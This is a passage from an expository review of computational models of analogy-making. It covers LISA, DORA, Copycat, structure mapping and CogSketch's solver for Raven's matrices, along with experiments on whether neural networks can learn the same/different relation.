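A puzzle about boys and dogs tests LISA's working-memory limit in a different way. Bill is smart and tall, Steve is smart, and Tom is timid and tall. Rover is hungry and friendly, Fido is hungry, and Blackie is frisky and friendly. The task is to match each boy with a dog, and only one pairing preserves the pattern: Bill with Rover, Steve with Fido and Tom with Blackie. Six of eight college students found it within three minutes, but people seem to do it by deliberate trial and error, perhaps after noticing that Steve and Fido have only one property each. ACME, an earlier program of Holyoak and Thagard's, weighs all possible matches at once and solves the puzzle as easily as it solves sensible analogies.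 LISA failed when it held one statement or five in working memory at a time. It succeeded only with all ten together, well beyond the supposed human limit. Replacing "Fido is hungry" with "Fido is clever" let LISA succeed one statement at a time, and a similar change made the puzzle easier for people.

### Remembering and using an analogy

LISA also accounts for why people often fail to think of an analogy that they can use. In a study by Keane, people read a story and, one to three days later, tried to solve the tumour problem that Hashemi and Tubau used, which has the same solution. Of those who had read about a surgeon treating a brain tumour, 88% retrieved the story, compared with 12% of those who had read a version of the fortress story. Once they had a cue to the story, about 86% of each group reached the solution. LISA's retrieval score was also higher for the surgeon story (0.43)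 than for the fortress story (0.23), with an abstract summary of the shared idea in between (0.34). The model then mapped all seven objects correctly from the surgeon story and six of the seven from the fortress story.

In the model, the difference arises because a situation in long-term memory can respond to the driver's features but can't form mapping connections with it. Retrieval therefore relies more on resemblance than mapping does. Ross had found this pattern with students learning probability formulas from word problems, such as one about assigning cars to mechanics. A later problem about assigning mechanics to cars prompted recall of the formula 22 percentage points more often than one about assigning students to counsellors. However, students filled in the formula correctly 16 points less often for the problem with reversed roles. LISA's scores showed the same pattern.

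A person's concerns also affect a mapping. Spellman and Holyoak gave people stories about two planets. On one, the country Barebrute was poorer than one neighbour and stronger than another, so it could correspond to either a poor country or a strong one on the other planet. People who had been thinking about wealth chose the poor country over the strong one by 43% to 35%, and those who had been thinking about armies chose the strong one by 65% to 29%. LISA's mappings shifted in the same directions when the relevant statement fired first and three times as often.

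These fits concern only the order of the results, not their size. Hummel and Holyoak also wrote the feature lists and set the order in which statements fired, assuming that people consider important facts earlier and more often. In the Barebrute simulation, the order and frequency of firing are the model's entire explanation of the result.

### Features in place of identical names

The engine matches only identical relations, with a few exceptions, but relations in LISA can match to varying degrees. *Loves* can correspond to *likes* because the two share features, and a description of heat that used *hotter-than* could match one about pressure if the modeller had given the relations enough features in common. LISA also ignores the order of arguments, so *parent-of* and *child-of* can match with their roles reversed.

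LISA can also match relations that take different numbers of arguments. Most people would agree that if "Abe is tall" and "Bill is short" are compared with "Chris is taller than Dean", Abe corresponds to Chris and Bill to Dean. Structure-mapping programs couldn't make this match, because *tall* takes one argument and *taller-than* takes two. LISA made it when *tall* shared one feature in four with the taller role, and *short* shared one in four with the shorter role.

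But this flexibility depends on the features. Someone chose the figure of one feature in four, and a different choice could have produced a different mapping. The risk of tailoring therefore moves from the names of the relations to their lists of features. The 1997 simulations were also small, partly because of the memory limits of the microcomputer that ran them, so they don't show how the method would handle the engine's physics problems.

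### How DORA learns a role by comparison

LISA needs a modeller to supply its roles as well as its features. *A Theory of the Discovery and Predication of Relational Concepts* (Doumas, Hummel and Sandhofer, 2008) presents DORA (Discovery Of Relations by Analogy), a descendant of LISA that learns roles itself. DORA starts with objects as plain lists of features and has to build *predicates*, which are separate units for properties or roles that can apply to any object.

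Take a drawing of a small red square inside a house and another of a small blue triangle inside a circle. Suppose that the square's list is *small*, *red*, *four-sided* and *enclosed*, and the triangle's is *small*, *blue*, *three-sided* and *enclosed*. When DORA compares the two shapes, both are active at once. *Enclosed* and *small* receive input from both, and the other features from only one. Each feature's activity is its input divided by the largest input that any feature receives,

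$$a_i = \frac{n_i}{\max(n)},$$

so *enclosed* and *small* reach 1 and the others reach 0.5. DORA then recruits a new unit, whose connection to each feature grows towards that feature's activity:

$$\Delta w_i = \gamma\,(a_i - w_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the strength of the connection and $\gamma$ the learning rate. The new unit ends up with connections of 1 to *enclosed* and *small* and 0.5 to the rest. This is a crude version of *inside*, and DORA binds it to one of the shapes as it would bind any role.

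*Small* is there by accident, and further comparison weakens its connection. Suppose DORA has made another crude version by comparing two large things that are each inside something else, with connections of 1 to *enclosed* and *large* and 0.5 to leftover features. Comparing the two versions gives *enclosed* an input of 2, *small* and *large* an input of 1 each, and each leftover feature 0.5. Dividing by the maximum gives the refined unit connections of 1 to *enclosed*, 0.5 to *small* and *large*, and 0.25 to each leftover feature. More comparisons bring the unit closer to representing *enclosed* alone.

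A feature that all the examples happen to share would never drop out, so early concepts should include such accidental features. In support, Doumas and colleagues cite evidence that infants do not at first represent spatial relations independently of the objects involved, and that children's earliest relational ideas include properties of the objects.

DORA learns *outside* by applying the same procedure to the house and the circle. It now has two one-place predicates for each drawing, inside(square) and outside(house) for one, and inside(triangle) and outside(circle) for the other. When it holds both pairs in working memory and one pair maps as a whole onto the other, DORA recruits a proposition unit for each pair, forming two-place relations such as contains(house, square). Relations with more roles can form in the same way.

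Learning predicates by comparing objects required a change to LISA's timing. In LISA, a role and its filler fire at the same moment, and they can be distinguished only because roles and objects use separate sets of features. With separate sets, *red* as a feature of an apple has nothing to do with *red* as a predicate, so comparing red things could never produce the predicate. DORA uses one set of features for both and fires each role just before its filler. For contains(house, square), the order is outside, house, inside, square, with a longer gap after each pair. Doumas and colleagues call this systematic asynchrony.

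DORA can apply LISA's methods of reasoning to whatever it has learned, but it does not specify what people choose to compare. If a child compared each of *t* objects with every other and then compared all the results, the number of units could grow like *t*⁴, reaching a hundred million for a hundred objects. Doumas and colleagues think that shared labels and prompts from adults keep the number down. The model also implies that people discover relations more easily when a task leads them to compare and map examples. Doumas and Hummel report this result in *Comparison and Mapping Facilitate Relation Discovery and Predication*.

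### Simulating children

Children also shift towards relational matches with pictures as they get older. When shown a dog chasing a cat, and then a boy chasing a girl with a cat in the background, three-year-olds tend to match the two cats, while five-year-olds tend to match the first cat with the girl, who is also being chased. DORA suggests that children can match only by the resemblance between whole objects until comparison has produced a predicate for being chased.

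*Individual Differences in Relational Learning and Analogical Reasoning* applies the model to a study that followed six- and seven-year-olds for about five months. In each of eight sessions, the children solved 20 four-term analogies made of simple shapes by drawing the missing figure, and they got feedback on errors. Although all the children had the same practice, the 71 of 80 with usable data fell into three groups. Some solved most of the problems analogically throughout, some rarely did, and some shifted from rarely to mostly doing so.

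The simulations attribute the groups' different results to inhibition, the ability to keep irrelevant material out of working memory. DORA learned relations from feature lists for 100, 200 or 300 trials, with low, medium or high inhibition, and LISA then used what DORA had learned to solve the problems. Weaker inhibition interfered with both learning and using the relations. With suitable settings, the combined model reproduced the accuracy and the kinds of error in all three groups. Because there were nine combinations of settings and only three curves to fit, the match shows only that differences in inhibition could have produced the results. A large study that followed children from school entry to adolescence also supports a role for inhibition. Early scores on an inhibition test predicted how fast the children's analogical skill grew, even after allowing for family background and short-term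 memory.

### Where the features come from

DORA explains how *enclosed* could become a role, but something must first detect enclosure. Doumas and colleagues point to a network that Hummel and Biederman published in 1992 as a partial answer. It recovered the parts of objects and the relations between them from line drawings, starting from a representation like that in V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision. It too faced the binding problem, since a cone above a brick has the same parts and relation as a brick above a cone, and it also used synchronised firing to keep track of what belonged together. Doumas and colleagues write that many of DORA's features are of the kind that became active in that network's third and fifth layers. They still describe important parts of the problem as largely unsolved.

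The later version of DORA starts from images. In *A Theory of Relation Learning and Cross-Domain Generalization* (2022), Doumas, Puebla and colleagues had it learn relations, including the features that make up their meaning, from simple visual stimuli and then play video games. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to hit a ball at bricks. A useful rule is to move the paddle right whenever it is left of the ball. If a network has one unit for "paddle at position 10, ball at position 11" and a different unit for "paddle at 12, ball at 15", what it learns about the first case won't help with the second. A predicate for *left-of* applies to both cases and would still apply on a wider screen.

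The paddle moves up and down in Pong but left and right in Breakout, so *above* and *below* must replace *left* and *right*. After learning one game, DORA applied its knowledge to the other by analogy on its first attempt. It also transferred between video games and an analogy-making task. One difficulty for any model with explicit relations is deciding which to act on. Doumas and colleagues solved this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's choices according to the rewards they bring.

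They argue that deep networks do not transfer in this way, because they store relations implicitly in their weights. They cite, for example, a network built to answer questions about relations between objects. It had learned to judge whether two shapes were the same, but its accuracy fell to chance on combinations of shape and colour that it hadn't met, such as cyan squares, although it had seen squares and cyan things separately. That network dates from 2017, so it is weak evidence about networks in general. The games are also visually simple. The program can't apply a rule about left-of(paddle, ball) until it has separated the paddle and the ball from everything else, which is much easier with a few plain blocks on an empty screen than in a photograph.

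### Taking LISA apart

Hummel and Heaton (2025), in *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought*, removed abilities from LISA to find out what each contributes. Every version kept binding by synchrony. To remove two-place relations, they replaced smaller-than(toy, box) with small(toy) and large(box), leaving the features unchanged. To remove the memory for correspondences, they set the learning rate of the mapping connections to zero instead of the usual 0.9. They also disabled LISA's usual way of copying whole statements from source to target, so every version had to draw inferences more simply, by binding a feature such as *can-walk-on* to the right object.

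Each version faced four tasks, with a single remembered example to go on:

- A cat sees a table and a bowl, and has a memory of walking on a shelf but not on a vase. The program has to infer that the table will bear walking on.
- A small toy can go on top of a large box, as a mouse once went on a breadbox. The toy's own features point misleadingly to a remembered fork, so the answer depends on the relation between toy and box.
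- A chimpanzee finds a stick with the shape of one that fetched termites and the colour of one that didn't. The program has to hold on to the correspondence based on shape when colour suggests a different one.
- An unfamiliar coffee maker has its water tank above the filter basket instead of beside it. Working out where to pour the water takes both the relation between the parts and a memory for which part corresponds to which.

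| Abilities in addition to binding | Table | Toy | Stick | Coffee maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | no | no | no |
| Two-place relations | yes | yes | no | no |
| Memory for correspondences | yes | no | yes | no |
| Both | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Neither ability made up for the lack of the other, and the extra abilities did not slow the program down on the simplest task. Hummel and Heaton ran the toy task twice with the most basic version of the program, once with the relation *smaller-than* in memory but not in perception. That run failed too. They therefore predict that people with Balint's syndrome, who can't see more than one object at a time, should be unable to judge whether one unfamiliar object will stack on another.

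The pattern is less surprising than it looks because Hummel and Heaton designed each task to require particular abilities and, in the harder three, arranged the features so that resemblance alone gave the wrong answer. They concede that it may seem obvious that a task about relations requires relations. But LISA can match statements with different numbers of arguments, so before the simulations it was possible that a good enough memory for correspondences could make two-place relations unnecessary. The results are evidence against this. The suggestion that symbolic thought evolved late because both abilities had to arise in the same species goes well beyond the simulations.

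Hummel and Heaton also address the objection that large language models solve some analogies without this machinery. They accept that these models may achieve some binding by adjusting their internal weighting to each input. To show the limits of this method, they asked three 2025 image generators from OpenAI and Google to draw a tent on the wing of a plane that is parked on the wing of a seagull. The systems often fused the plane with the bird or put things on the wrong wing. The prompt tests drawing rather than analogy, and those systems are no longer current. LISA can't attempt the prompt at all. In the cat's task, the program received the table as a statement, large-flat(table), with a list of features that Hummel and Heaton had written: two sizes, an orientation, *level*, *brown* and *matte*.

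## From an image to a list of relations

To produce a statement like large-flat(table) without Hummel and Heaton's help, a program would have to start from a picture. Suppose the picture is a 200-by-200-pixel drawing of five shapes on a white background. A black square outline has a small black disc at its centre. A black triangle, smaller than the square, lies above and to the right of it. Below the square, two equal grey circles, smaller than the disc, touch each other. A matching program needs statements such as inside(disc, square), but the drawing consists of 40,000 brightness values.

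### Which pixels form an object

A simple way to find objects is to start at any pixel that isn't white, collect every non-white pixel connected to it, call the result an object, and repeat with the pixels that are left. On this drawing the method finds four objects instead of five, because it merges the touching circles into a figure of eight. A rule that cuts shapes at their narrowest point would separate the circles, but it would also cut a dumbbell in half.

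Five may not be the right number. *Same/different in visual reasoning* (Forbus and Lovett, 2020) describes CogSketch, a program that can represent the same drawing as edges, whole objects or groups of objects. The square becomes four lines and the triangle three when the drawing is represented as edges, and the two circles become one pair when it is represented as groups.

The best level of description depends on the task. In one test, people look at an array of figures and pick the one that doesn't belong. The CogSketch model of this test looks for what most of the figures have in common. If no figure stands out, it redescribes them all at another level and tries again. Its accuracy is comparable to people's, and it fails on the problems that people find hard. Lovett and Forbus disabled parts of the model to imitate Americans and the Munduruku of the Amazon. The results suggested that Americans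 do well with groups of objects but have trouble with the edges inside an object, and that the Munduruku show the opposite pattern. Behavioural studies have yet to test this hypothesis.

### Which relations to look for

Next, the program needs a vocabulary. Ten relations between two things would be a modest one: *above*, *below*, *left-of*, *right-of*, *inside*, *contains*, *touches*, *larger-than*, *same-shape-as* and *same-colour-as*. Each can apply to any ordered pair of different objects, and five objects make 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs. A single second-order relation, such as *cause*, can then link any of the resulting statements to any other:

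$$10 \times 20 = 200, \qquad 200 \times 199 = 39{,}800.$$

There are therefore 200 candidate statements about pairs of shapes and another 39,800 about pairs of statements. At the level of edges, the drawing has ten elements, and the same vocabulary gives 900 statements about pairs of elements and 809,100 about pairs of statements.

Most candidates are false, and the program can eliminate many by measurement. If it gives each pair of shapes one direction, 45 of the 200 statements are true of this drawing: 18 about direction, 9 about size, 8 about colour, 6 about shape, and 4 about containment and touching. Measurement helps much less with the second-order statements. The program can't determine from the pixels whether one fact about the drawing causes another, yet the engine's preference for connected systems depends on statements of this kind.

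### Where a measurement becomes a category

Position varies continuously, but *above* is either true or false. Suppose the program measures how far the line between the centres of two shapes tilts from the vertical. It records *above* if the tilt is at most 45 degrees and *right-of* if it is greater. The line from the square to the triangle tilts by 44 degrees, so the program records above(triangle, square).

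In a second drawing, the only difference is that this line tilts by 46 degrees. If the centres are 100 pixels apart, the triangle has moved about three and a half pixels. The program now writes right-of(triangle, square) instead of above(triangle, square), and its statements about the disc and the triangle change too, because the disc has the same centre as the square. A person would call the drawings practically identical, but the engine matches only identical relations, so it finds no match for above(triangle, square) or for any higher-order statement that has it as an argument.

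Moving the threshold only makes the problem occur for other arrangements of the shapes. If the program records *above* whenever one centre is higher and *right-of* whenever one is further right, both relations hold at 44 and at 46 degrees. But a shape directly over another would then switch between *left-of* and *right-of* with a shift of a pixel or two. The program could instead keep the measured quantity in the statement, as in greater(height(triangle), height(square)), which is true at either tilt. This works here, provided someone has decided that height is worth measuring.

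### Which object has which role, and which facts matter

When a detector finds a disc, a square and an instance of *inside*, the program must still work out which shape is inside the other by checking which outline surrounds the other. Argument order does not matter for *touches*, but a matcher that compares arguments position by position will treat touches(left circle, right circle) and touches(right circle, left circle) as different unless someone has declared the relation symmetric.

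Even a list of all 45 true statements doesn't show which are relevant, because that depends on the comparison. If the other picture shows a coin in a purse, the useful fact is that the disc is inside the square. If it shows a kite over a house, the triangle and the square matter and the disc doesn't. A program that writes a short description of the first drawing before it has any information about the second has to guess which facts to include. If it includes everything, the matcher gets the kind of long, flat list that slows the engine most.

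### The objection of 1992

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) took this dependence on context as a reason to reject the whole method. They used the term *high-level perception* for making sense of complex data at a conceptual level, and argued that models which start from hand-coded descriptions leave it out and so distort our picture of thinking. They mainly criticized the Structure-Mapping Engine and BACON, a model of scientific discovery. They also rejected the defence that a separate "representation module" could one day supply the descriptions.

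The weaker claim is that hand-coding hides the hard part of analogy. Hofstadter made this point in a review of related work by Holyoak and Thagard, writing that their method shrank each situation into "a tiny, frozen caricature of itself". The stronger claim is that describing and matching cannot be separated even in principle, however good the describing program is. *The computational modeling of analogy making* (2002), a review of the field, presents the 1992 paper as a call to add the building of descriptions to the usual stages of analogy and to run the stages in parallel.

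### Copycat: a program that revises its descriptions

Hofstadter's group offered a program as an alternative. *The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 1995) describes Copycat, which solves puzzles about strings of letters, such as "If abc changes to abd, what should mrrjjj change to?"

Copycat starts with only the identity of each letter and a label on the leftmost and rightmost letter of each string, and adds the rest as it runs. It can put a *bond* between neighbouring letters that are identical or adjacent in the alphabet, combine bonded letters into a *group*, and build a *bridge* between a part of one string and its counterpart in another. To do this, it uses a network of about 60 concepts called the *Slipnet*, which includes the letters, *successor*, *rightmost*, *group* and *opposite*. Related concepts can stand in for each other across a bridge, so a single letter in one string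 can correspond to a group in the other. Hofstadter and Mitchell call this substitution a *slippage*.

Small pieces of code called codelets propose, test, build and tear down structures. The program picks the next codelet at random, with a bias towards urgent ones. A number called the *temperature* starts at 100 and falls as the structures become more coherent. As it falls, the choices become less random.

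Mitchell (2001), in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, follows one run on mrrjjj:

| Stage | Structures in place | Temperature | Answer if it stopped there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 codelets | one bond, between the last two j's | 94 | |
| 96 codelets | a–b–c linked as successors; c paired with the last j | 76 | |
| a little later | abc and jjj grouped; rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor" | 53 | mrrjjk |
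| 225 codelets | c paired with the whole group jjj; by chance, a worse rule, "replace the rightmost letter by D" | 58 | mrrddd |
| 480 codelets | the better rule back, but c paired with the single j again | still fairly high | mrrjjk |
| later | m treated as a group of one, parallel to rr and jjj | 36 | mrrkkk |
| end | group lengths 1–2–3 linked as successors and matched to a–b–c | 11 | mrrjjjj |

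The key step was treating m as a group. Someone looking at mrrjjj alone would probably not call a single letter a group, but Copycat did because it had already found two groups in the string and was searching for more. Once m had a length of 1, the three lengths (1, 2, 3) formed a rising sequence like abc, although the letters themselves do not. The rule became "replace the length of the rightmost group by its successor", so three j's became four.

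Copycat's choices are random, so its answer varies. In 1,000 runs it gave mrrkkk 705 times and mrrjjjj only 42 times. But the runs that ended in mrrjjjj had a lower average final temperature, 21 against 43 for mrrkkk, which means Copycat rated the less obvious answer higher. This is a working example of what Chalmers and colleagues wanted, because the description of mrrjjj by its group lengths arose during the comparison with abc. A program that had fixed its description beforehand might well have left the lengths out.

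### The reply of 1998

Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, agreed that comparing two things can change how people describe them. They cited an experiment with drawings of three creatures, one of which had a hand that could be seen as having three or four prongs. People who listed what it shared with a three-pronged creature said that both had three prongs, while those who compared it with a four-pronged creature said four.

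They denied that this makes the two processes inseparable. The lungs and the circulation depend on each other completely, yet physiologists learn a great deal by studying them as separate, interacting systems. A first look at the ambiguous hand might record only some bumps. Matching it against the other creature would then suggest an inference, perhaps that the hand has a fourth prong, and the visual system would go back to check the fourth bump. Matching and describing would alternate but remain separate modules.

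The physics-learning program PHINEAS already alternated in this way, though not with pictures. In one example, it received a description of the temperature changes when a hot brick goes into cold water. It had no theory of heat, so it searched its stored examples, found one in which flowing liquid evens out two pressures, and used the engine to carry the explanation over. This left gaps, such as what corresponds to the pipe, which the program filled from its general knowledge, for instance that an object immersed in a liquid touches it. It then matched again and tested the extended theory against the original observation.

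Forbus and colleagues also argued that Copycat itself relies on hand-coding. Its input is three strings of typed characters, with no image or lines, so it cannot detect that b looks like p upside down. Its designers set the links between concepts by hand, along with a number for each concept that governs how readily it slips. Copycat can therefore match two different relations only if someone has foreseen the pair. Forbus and colleagues illustrated this limit with an imagined puzzle in which abc changes to abd and the solver has to change "Mercury, Venus, Earth" into either "Mercury, Venus, Mars" or "Mercury, Venus, Jupiter". The structure-mapping engine could align order in the alphabet with closeness to the sun if both descriptions used *greater*. Copycat would need a ready-made link between the two relations.

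The same kind of remedy works for the engine's rigidity. The engine can't match louder(Fred, Gina) with bigger(Bruno, Peewee), but it can once both are rewritten as comparisons of quantities, greater(loudness(Fred), loudness(Gina)) and greater(size(Bruno), size(Peewee)). Forbus and colleagues call this *re-representation*, and rewriting *above* as a comparison of heights is another example. Kotovsky and Gentner found something similar in four-year-olds, who at first chose at random when asked whether black-grey-black goes with big-little-big or with big-big-little. After intensive practice within one dimension, or after learning a word for the symmetrical pattern, they could see the match.

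PHINEAS is good evidence against the claim that describing and matching cannot be separated in principle. So is Copycat itself, since Mitchell's own 1993 analysis divided it into parts that build descriptions and parts that compare them. The weaker complaint still stands. Forbus and colleagues conceded that some of the engine's descriptions contained very little meaning, and that the engine was not yet flexible enough to capture human processing fully. They pointed out that PHINEAS handled 88 relations in one problem, while Copycat built 15 in another, but a larger description is not necessarily harder to obtain. PHINEAS received its brick as statements about temperature, and in the planets puzzle somebody still has to describe both the alphabet and the solar system with the word *greater*.

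Ichien and colleagues fairly remark that advocates of the perceptual view also relied on hand-coded problems. Burns (1995), reviewing *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, a collection of work by Hofstadter's group, had already noted as a potential criticism that the designer writes Copycat's codelets in advance. Mitchell wrote in 2001 that success on richer material such as visual images had yet to be demonstrated, though she expected it. Neither side had a program that could find the disc in a drawing of five shapes by this method.

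*Pixels over Symbols* (2026) compares models that process sequences of pictures of objects with models that receive a code of 85 numbers for each picture, plus a label for the task. The code gives the object's category (out of 8), its identity (out of 64), its place on a three-by-three grid, its rotation and its size. The models that worked from the images, through a pretrained vision network, behaved more like people. They were not doing analogies, but the result supports the 1992 complaint that tidy, hand-coded input can make a model less like the mind it is meant to explain.

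### Same or different

The easiest way to test whether a program can get a relation from pixels is to have it decide whether two shapes are the same. This is the simplest relation available, since it involves only two objects and the order of the arguments doesn't matter.

Fleuret, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test*, created 23 problems. Each has two classes of image, made of simple closed black curves on white, and the solver has to learn from examples how the classes differ. In problem 1, one class contains two identical shapes and the other two different ones. In problem 9, the largest of three shapes lies between the other two. Problem 20 depends on whether one shape is the mirror image of the other across the line midway between them. People needed about six examples on average to learn problem 20. Learning programs of the time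 did badly on many of the problems.

Convolutional networks had by then overtaken people at sorting photographs into a thousand categories, but they still struggled with some of these problems. In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) trained nine networks, with two, four or six convolutional layers, on all 23 problems and kept the best score for each problem. The networks learned many of the problems about position satisfactorily but did uniformly worse on those about sameness. On problem 20, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million examples.

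The problems differ in appearance as well as in the relation to be identified, so Ricci and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They placed small squares of random black and white cells on a blank background and labelled the same images in two ways. One set of labels recorded whether the squares were arranged horizontally or vertically, with the boundary at 45 degrees, and the other recorded whether at least two squares were identical. They trained a new network ten times for each set of labels, using 20 million images each time.

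With the labels for position, every run learned almost immediately and reached nearly 100% accuracy. With the labels for sameness, learning was slower and often failed, and over half the runs stayed at chance once the image was more than 60 pixels wide. Networks with more filters or layers showed the same trend. They reached higher accuracy when they learned, but failed to learn more often.

Enlarging the squares made no difference. A square of 3 × 3 cells has 512 possible patterns and one of 7 × 7 has over 500 trillion, so a network that memorised patterns should have done much worse on the larger squares. Ricci and colleagues suggest that the network instead learns *subtraction templates*, each with a positive region and a negative region. If identical squares fall on the two regions, the sum is zero. Each template works for only one relative placement of the squares, and the number of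 placements grows with the image. Two four-pixel squares can have about 12,700 positions relative to each other in a 60-pixel image, and about 124,600 in a 180-pixel one. A network that relies on templates can therefore compare squares only at the distances and angles its templates cover, and has no general rule for sameness.

In related experiments by the same group, the difficulty disappeared when each item came in its own input channel. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from separating the objects, which hand-coding does for a matching program. Ricci and colleagues proposed that networks need something like the brain's feedback connections, which support attention and the grouping of features into objects. They also mention that newborn ducklings can learn the concept of sameness from a single example.

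Later results weakened the claims that networks need feedback for such tasks and that convolutional networks generally fail at them. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that feedback might not be necessary, and by then several groups had trained convolutional networks to tell same from different with abstract shapes. But in 2022 Puebla and Bowers tested networks trained on problem 1 with new images of the same relation. The networks were usually right when the new shapes resembled the old ones, such as other regular or irregular outlines, and wrong when they consisted of lines or arrows. *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023) ran similar tests on newer designs, including some built to separate an image into objects. Some did better than others on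 particular kinds of image, but none did well on all of them.

Two changes in training have helped more. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) takes networks already trained extensively on other images and trains them further on same-different problems. It tests both convolutional networks and *vision transformers*, which divide an image into patches and compare every patch with every other. Both kinds could then judge new objects from the same source as the training objects, and some of the transformers could also handle quite different kinds of image. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) uses *meta-learning*, which trains a network across many small tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. Convolutional designs that had failed to generalise after ordinary training succeeded after meta-learning.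 The failures of 2018 therefore came more from training networks from scratch on one narrow task than from a fixed limit of convolutional networks.

Scenes with several relations to choose between are harder. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) find that the number of objects in a scene still affects whether current vision-language models match by relation. A network can also judge sameness without extracting it as a relation. The networks in these experiments output one of two labels for a whole image. In Ricci and colleagues' test, "same" was correct if any two items were identical, and the network never had to indicate which two. On the drawing of five shapes, such a network could correctly answer "same" because of the grey circles, but a matching program would still have no statement that the left and right circles are the same shape.

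## A structure-mapping program for Raven's matrices

*Modeling Visual Problem Solving as Analogical Reasoning* (Lovett and Forbus, 2017) describes the most complete attempt to run structure mapping on visual material. The program takes the Standard Progressive Matrices, a version of Raven's test with 60 problems in five sets of twelve, labelled A to E. Set A shows a patterned picture with a piece cut out, Set B uses two-by-two grids, and Sets C to E use three-by-three grids with eight possible answers. An influential earlier program by Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990) solved 32 of 34 problems from a harder version of the test, but the researchers wrote its problem descriptions by hand. Lovett and Forbus's program computes most of its descriptions from drawings and uses the Structure-Mapping Engine to compare them.

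### What a person supplies

Lovett and Forbus redrew each problem from the test booklet in PowerPoint, with one shape for each object, and imported the shapes into CogSketch, which can describe a drawing as edges, objects or groups. Forbus, Usher and colleagues (2011) explain in *CogSketch* that the user, rather than the program, divides the ink into objects. The user can also label what each object stands for, much as people who sketch together tend to say what they are drawing. The two touching grey circles that a simple program merged into a figure of eight would cause no trouble here, because a person would have drawn two circles.

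Lovett and Forbus preferred closed shapes and long straight lines when deciding what counted as one object. They laid a grid over each problem to mark its cells, and in Set A they labelled the picture and the hole. In one problem they replaced dashed lines with grey ones because CogSketch can't recognise dashes. The last problem, E12, was hard to redraw and needed a method the program lacks, so they counted it as a failure.

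Once it has the shapes, the program computes the relations between them, such as whether one is above or to the right of another, contains it, or overlaps it. It also records attributes of each object, such as whether it is open or closed, curved, symmetrical, filled, or large for that problem. It can group similar objects that form an evenly spaced line, and it can split an object into edges and record which are parallel and which corners point inwards. If rotating, reflecting or resizing one shape turns it into another, the program gives both the same arbitrary label, such as Type-1, for that problem only. Because it doesn't rely on names for shapes, it can handle a kind of shape that nobody planned for.

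Lovett and Forbus also chose which relations and attributes the program looks for. They admit that there is no straightforward way to make the list complete, and they built it around three tasks: Raven's matrices, four-term analogies with shapes, and picking the odd one out. The program uses the same list for the shape analogies and almost the same list for the odd-one-out task, which reduces the risk that the list is tailored to one test. Lovett, Forbus and Usher (2010) wrote in *A Structure-Mapping Model of Raven's Progressive Matrices* that an earlier version computes all its representations automatically, but they explain later in the paper that this covers the relations and not the division of the image into objects.

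### One problem from start to finish

To keep the real test secret, Lovett and Forbus made up similar problems. In one of them, the top row shows an arrow and a circle. The arrow starts to the left of the circle, is inside it in the second cell and is to its right in the third, and it turns 90 degrees clockwise at each step. Other shapes do the same in the middle row. The bottom row has a rectangle and a trapezoid, and its third cell is missing. Leaving out the attributes, the descriptions of the top and bottom rows include these relations:

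| Cell | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right-of(circle, arrow) | right-of(trapezoid, rectangle) |
| 2 | contains(circle, arrow) | contains(trapezoid, rectangle) |
| 3 | right-of(arrow, circle) | missing |

The program first compares neighbouring cells. In the top row, the engine matches circle with circle and arrow with arrow. The program then compares the edges of each matched pair of shapes and finds that the arrow has turned by 90 degrees. To find the angle, it matches the edges of the two arrows by how the edges within each arrow relate to one another, measures the rotation between one pair of matched edges, and checks that the same rotation fits all the other pairs.

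Next, the program records the differences as statements. Between the first two cells, right-of(circle, arrow) disappears, contains(circle, arrow) appears and the arrow rotates. Between the second and third, contains(circle, arrow) disappears, right-of(arrow, circle) appears and the arrow rotates again. Lovett and Forbus call such a list a *pattern of variance*. Because the list consists of statements, the engine can compare it with another list just as it compares two cells.

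The program also makes a pattern for the middle row and matches the two patterns. The engine scores their similarity from 0 to 1, and the program accepts a score above 0.80. Lovett and Forbus found that any threshold from 0.67 to 0.87 would have given the same results. The program then keeps only what the two patterns share, which is that one object moves right through another while rotating.

To fill the gap, the program compares the incomplete bottom row with one of the complete rows. It matches the rectangle to the arrow, although the two look little alike, because each is the smaller shape that turns and moves inside the larger one. It then applies the remaining changes from the complete row, substituting the bottom row's shapes. It removes contains(trapezoid, rectangle), adds right-of(rectangle, trapezoid) and turns the rectangle another 90 degrees. The resulting description of the missing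 cell puts the rectangle on the right but doesn't specify its exact position. The program picks whichever of the eight options matches this description most closely.

### When the images fail to align

In another of the made-up problems, every row contains a circle, a square and a diamond, in a different order each time. Each row also contains a group of small squares, a horizontal line and an ellipse, paired differently with the larger shapes each time. Descriptions of the changes from cell to cell match poorly between rows, because a circle becomes a square in the top row and a diamond becomes a circle in the middle one. When this happens, the program tries other ways of describing the rows. It can list the contents of each cell instead of the changes, and it can list objects without recording which cell they share. With both adjustments the rows match perfectly. The bottom row lacks a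 circle and a horizontal line, so the program looks for an answer option that has both.

Sometimes the program finds no good match because of how it has divided the images into objects. Suppose one cell shows a square with an X inside it and the next shows an hourglass, made of the X's two diagonals and the square's top and bottom edges. At first the program compares a square and an X with an hourglass. Because the unmatched shapes share some edges, it breaks them up, matches the edges and puts those that correspond back together. The first cell then consists of an hourglass and two vertical lines, and the cells differ only by the two lines. Lovett and Forbus call this *complex perceptual reorganization*. In a simpler form, one object contains all the edges of another, and the program only has to cut the larger one in two.

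If this regrouping used all three cells of a complete row, the program can't repeat it in the bottom row, which is missing a cell. So it tries each of the eight options in the gap, works out the pattern for the completed row, and picks the option whose pattern best matches those of the rows above.

The program describes the images, compares the descriptions, and redescribes the images only when a comparison goes badly. Forbus, Gentner and colleagues had defended this arrangement against Chalmers, French and Hofstadter. Lovett and Forbus argue that the program shows perception and mapping can work in sequence on a large set of problems. Because a person drew the initial objects, the result supports their view of redescription but not of a first description from raw pixels.

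### The program's score and people's difficulties

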